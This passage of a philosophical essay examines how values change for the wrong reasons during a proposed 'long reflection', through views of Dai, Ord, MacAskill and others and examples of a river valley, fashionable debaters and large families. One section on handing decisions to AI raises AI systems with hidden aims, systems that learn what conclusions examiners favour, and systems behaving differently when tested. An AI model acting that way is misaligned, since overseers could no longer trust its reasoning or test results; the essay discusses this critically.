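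Torges allows one exception. If there are moral facts, and grasping them is overwhelmingly motivating, learning them would be enough to change people. On other views, someone could know the moral truth and not care about it. Torges also warns against letting AI work out what we would come to value and act on it before we have changed ourselves. After thousands of years of reflection, our future selves would want worlds that we neither understand nor care about, and we would have to live in them with our current values.

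### Dai's doubts about the people reflecting

Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks the name "long reflection" wrongly suggests that humanity's main problem is a lack of time to think. Dai proposes "Long Self-Correction" instead, because people have flaws that more thinking may not fix, such as being bad at philosophy and not realising how bad they are.

Two of the flaws on Dai's list bear on motivated value change. The first concerns status. Power and social standing are a large part of human motivation, yet hardly anyone mentions them when discussing how to make the long-term future go well. Dai says that morality is in practice a kind of status game, and that in most places this game discourages careful philosophy. The second is that people are easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship or plausible philosophical arguments, all of which can also lead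 them astray when nobody is manipulating them.

If Dai is right, motivated value change would happen all the time during a long reflection, and the people judging other people's motives would have the same motives themselves.

Ord agrees with much of this and sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He is more optimistic because of what people have achieved over the past three thousand years, often when only a few isolated thinkers had the freedom to consider such questions. He expects humanity to succeed if it removes the traps it could get stuck in and then allows enough time. He wouldn't give the process a formal structure, since philosophy has progressed without one. This also makes him less worried that a bad initial design would doom it.

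Ord and Dai disagree about what has to come first. Ord would "put out the current fires" before settling down to think. Dai believes humanity will be secure only once the correction is largely complete, because flawed people could lock in a mistake or stop early out of overconfidence. Ord replies that he would expect traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

His historical evidence is weaker than it looks, since we measure past progress by the values we now hold. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might be dangerous if moral change is a random walk and we have been lucky so far, in which case a thousand more years might make our values worse. MacAskill answered that moral change isn't random in general, because many forces act on what people believe. But that is reassuring only if the forces that favour good values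 are strong compared with the others.

One commenter on Dai's essay suggests that technology explains much of the apparent moral progress. Machines made it cheaper to do without slaves, and cameras gave public figures a reason to look kind. If so, many people may have adopted better values because doing so benefited them, like the merchants who became tolerant because they wanted foreign customers. The change could still be a real improvement, but these people might stop being decent when it no longer benefited them. A society planning to rely on its values for thousands of years would want to know how many of those values it had learned and how many it had adopted for their benefits.

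### Handing decisions to reflective machines

One response to human weakness is to give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes revise their values as a result. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, argues for this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* and gives three reasons. Developers can aim to make AI virtuous, whereas humans evolved without any such aim. AI could also become far more intelligent than people, and it could decide faster in a period of very rapid change.

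The essay also argues that small moral errors could make the future far worse. According to totalism, only the total amount of welfare matters. According to critical-level theories, adding a happy life makes the world better only if that life is happy enough. The best world by critical-level standards might contain about 1 per cent of the value that a totalist thinks possible, and the totalist's best world might be actively bad by critical-level standards. If there are no moral facts to discover, Bentham's Bulldog would have AI work out a compromise among the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that this compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of a world optimised for the right values, if there are any. A future left to human control, on the same guess, would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. These guesses explain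 why the author is willing to take such a drastic step.

Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions for the handover. There should be strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, and the systems should first have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. They should not want to lock in their present values. Their desires should be fairly stable and change only for good reasons. This last condition relies on something close to the distinction between right-kind and wrong-kind reasons.

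That condition is about as hard to check for a machine as for the ambitious judge. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers could assess the quality of a system's arguments, but a system that had only picked up which conclusions its examiners liked might argue very well for them. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) says that advanced AI must be both able and disposed to do the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He expects the ability to come eventually by default and worries more about the disposition.

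Researchers could run copies of an AI system with different rewards, or show them the same arguments in different orders, and see whether their conclusions changed. They couldn't do this with the judge, who can't live through the same months again with the opposite incentive. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes a similar thought experiment, in which simulated copies of a person discover the same thinkers in a different order. The method would work only if the AI copies behaved as they would outside a test.

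Even a successful handover would leave people's own values unchanged. Bentham's Bulldog can accept this, since on some plausible views the quality of decisions matters rather than who makes them, and voters already hand power to representatives. Torges objects that people would still face the original choice between a system that served their present values and one that served the values they would hold after reflection, and that no AI could tell them which to pick.

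### A shared value that ends a war

Suppose that during a long reflection, two peoples have been fighting over a river valley for generations. A mediator realises that the war would end if both came to revere the valley as a place that nobody may own. Their assemblies agree to adopt this reverence to end the war. Schools teach it, families hold ceremonies on the riverbank, and within fifty years nearly everyone sincerely reveres the valley.

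The distinction applies directly to this case because everyone knows that the two peoples adopted the value for the sake of peace. Peace comes from their shared reverence, not from any merit in the valley, and revering a hill would have worked just as well. Peace was therefore an excellent reason of the wrong kind. Philosophers who deny that benefits are reasons for attitudes would call it a reason to cultivate reverence, and those who disagree would call it a reason to revere the valley. Both can say that the assemblies acted well without discovering anything about what deserves reverence.

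If the mediator had proposed tolerance instead, there would be an object-given reason to favour it as a means to peace. Tolerant people leave their neighbours alone, so tolerance itself helps to prevent war. This would not settle whether tolerance is also worth valuing for its own sake.

The danger in the valley case is that, two centuries later, a philosopher may notice that two peoples with very different traditions both revere the valley, and may take their agreement as evidence that such places are sacred. Their agreement would be some evidence if they had reached this view independently, but they agree because their ancestors arranged it. Someone should point out this shared origin before humanity designs its first settlements on other planets around protecting sacred valleys.

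Their descendants might still learn the value. Children who spend their summers by the river may come to appreciate its beauty and the life in it. They would give good evidence of this if they started criticising their own people's ceremonies for damaging the riverbank, as the contented judge came to criticise her own leniency towards fluent offenders.

### A fashionable opinion

In a hypothetical city that holds public debates about the good life, the view that a good life must include hardship becomes fashionable. Debaters who come round to it attract students, invitations and admiring audiences, while those who resist it begin to seem shallow. After thirty years nearly all the debaters accept it, each with thoughtful arguments about courage, sympathy and the satisfaction of overcoming difficulty.

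All these arguments concern hardship, so judging by the reasons they give, the debaters seem to have learned something. Perhaps they have, or perhaps the hope of admiration made weak arguments look strong, as the promotion may have done for the ambitious judge. The distinction identifies what we would need to find out, but we can't apply it to the debaters without evidence of their motives.

Some of that evidence may be available. If the debaters voted differently in a secret ballot, many were probably saying what was expected. If most had changed their minds before the view brought any status, status can't explain the change. It would also help to find a city where the opposite view was fashionable, or to ask people who had left public life and no longer needed an audience.

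Without such evidence, the number of converts can be very misleading. Take the invented figures from the promotion example, where an unrewarded convert multiplies the odds that a view is correct by 6 and a rewarded one by 9/8. Two unrewarded converts who judged independently would multiply the odds by 6 × 6 = 36. It takes about thirty rewarded converts to have the same effect, because

(9/8)³⁰ ≈ 34.

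Even this gives the debaters' agreement too much weight, because it assumes that the thirty judged independently, and people who follow a fashion watch each other closely. Near-unanimous agreement in a city may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two hermits who reached the same view separately.

As with the promotion, evidence that status influenced the debaters wouldn't show that they were wrong. Status can also be a good influence, since a city that admired people for finding mistakes in popular arguments might learn faster than one that admired nobody.

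### Large families

A value can also spread without anyone being rewarded for adopting it. Suppose one person in ten belongs to a tradition that values large families for their own sake. Its members have more children than other people do, and the children grow up with the same value. Nobody converts from outside or adopts the value for its benefits.

Let the odds of holding the value be the number of people who hold it divided by the number who don't. They start at 1 to 9. Suppose they grow by 2 per cent a year, as they would if the tradition grew at that rate while the rest of the population stayed the same size. After *t* years the odds are

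1/9 × 1.02^*t*.

Half the population holds the value when the odds reach 1, which happens when 1.02^*t* = 9. So

*t* = ln 9 ÷ ln 1.02 ≈ 111 years.

Slower growth also matters over the periods that MacAskill and Ord had in mind.

| Yearly growth in the odds | Years to go from 10% to 50% of the population | Years to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 111 | 222 |
| 0.5% | 441 | 881 |
| 0.1% | about 2,200 | about 4,400 |

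At a tenth of a per cent a year, nobody would notice the change in a lifetime, but after ten thousand years fewer than one person in two thousand would lack the value. One advantage of a short reflection is that differences in birth rates would not matter over a few months.

The distinction between right-kind and wrong-kind reasons hardly applies here. It concerns people's reasons for holding or adopting values, and the tradition's growth was nobody's reason for doing either. A mother of eight may value a large family for the loyalty between her children and the noise at dinner. These are right-kind reasons, and she may well have learned the worth of what she values. The same could be true of every other member of the tradition. Even so, the society's values would have changed because of birth rates, which have no obvious connection with whether large families are worth valuing.

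It is more useful to ask what the value's spread is evidence of. In this example, the value would have spread equally fast whether or not it was worth holding, so its rise from a tenth of the population to half should leave our opinion of it unchanged. It would be a mistake to treat the new majority as if half of humanity had thought about the matter and agreed. The spread isn't evidence against the value either, and it gives nobody grounds to call the parents corrupt.

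Real traditions also lose members. If people tended to leave when they found the value empty and stay when they found it rewarding in itself, the tradition's growth would be some evidence of its worth. The proportion of grown children who freely stay would be better evidence than the total number of members. Ord expects people to notice this kind of slow change, but they would have to see it in population figures, because nobody's own reasons would reveal it.

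### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct protection against fashion is to stop rewarding people for their conclusions. The city could give its debaters secure posts, publish arguments anonymously, and award prizes for finding errors on any side. This would do nothing about large families, and the people of the valley wouldn't want it, since they agreed because of the reward.

Abolishing prizes for debaters might also make the debates worse. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole* suggests that people might reflect more carefully without competition for status, but also that competition may stop them from adopting values they wouldn't be motivated to live by. A commenter on Dai's essay argues that status is what motivates most people to do anything at all. If that is even partly true, a city that abolished the prizes might end up with fewer debaters, and it still couldn't stop people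 from enjoying their friends' approval.

Another safeguard is to keep some communities separate, so that they consider the arguments in different orders and under different intellectual fashions. If they then came to the same view, their agreement would be stronger evidence for it than agreement within one city. But separation keeps people from hearing about their mistakes. Another of Dai's commenters thinks moral progress has come largely from ideas spreading among people with different blind spots, who correct one another. Separation can also trap a child in a community that teaches her to obey. A sensible compromise might be for communities to reach a first judgment separately and then compare their reasons, with everyone free to move. They would lose some independence each time they compared reasons.

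People could also record why they made each change. A record would help most in the valley, where a short note that the assemblies wanted to end a war could prevent the philosopher's mistake two centuries later. It would help less in the city, because people sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with how they came to their views. The record should therefore include circumstances as well as reasons, such as who stood to gain, what the best objections were, and who still disagreed. For large families, births and departures would be more informative than anyone's stated reasons. Keeping such records would put privacy at risk, since a government could easily misuse files on its citizens' moral opinions and what they gained from them. People might also find it more embarrassing to change their minds once their reasons were on file.

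Finally, people could try to keep every change reversible. Schubert (2021), in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's objection that ordinary life is full of irreversible change. Many small local choices are correlated, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Hanson argues that preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Ord answers that he and MacAskill never proposed freezing everything, only delaying radical steps.

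Ord's answer works for technology but less well for values. Having a third child is not a radical step, and no reasonable version of the long reflection would forbid it, but choices like that could transform humanity's values within a few centuries. A law is reversible only while enough people still want to reverse it. The institutions that protect reversibility could themselves become permanent. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill warns of "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment turns into a longer one. He also hopes that short periods of reflection could lengthen in the same way.

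Some people think a long reflection would make humanity stagnate. One critic argues that societies that misunderstood the world have suffered for it in war and trade, and that without those pressures humanity would lose the habit of careful thought. Ideas would spread because they were fun to believe, made people look good, or shamed those who disagreed. Without economic growth, the critic adds, people could get richer only at each other's expense, and many moral arguments would become ways to claim a larger share.

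This is a serious objection to a reflection that halts growth. But success in war or trade shows at most that people understand the world, not that they value the right things. Slave traders could be excellent navigators, and the large families would have won a kind of competition without showing that their value was correct. The critic's point is more convincing for factual beliefs and habits of reasoning, which moral thinking also needs. Ord's version would keep more of the practical pressure because ordinary invention and trade could continue, but it would also keep many of the rewards that made the debaters' agreement hard to interpret.
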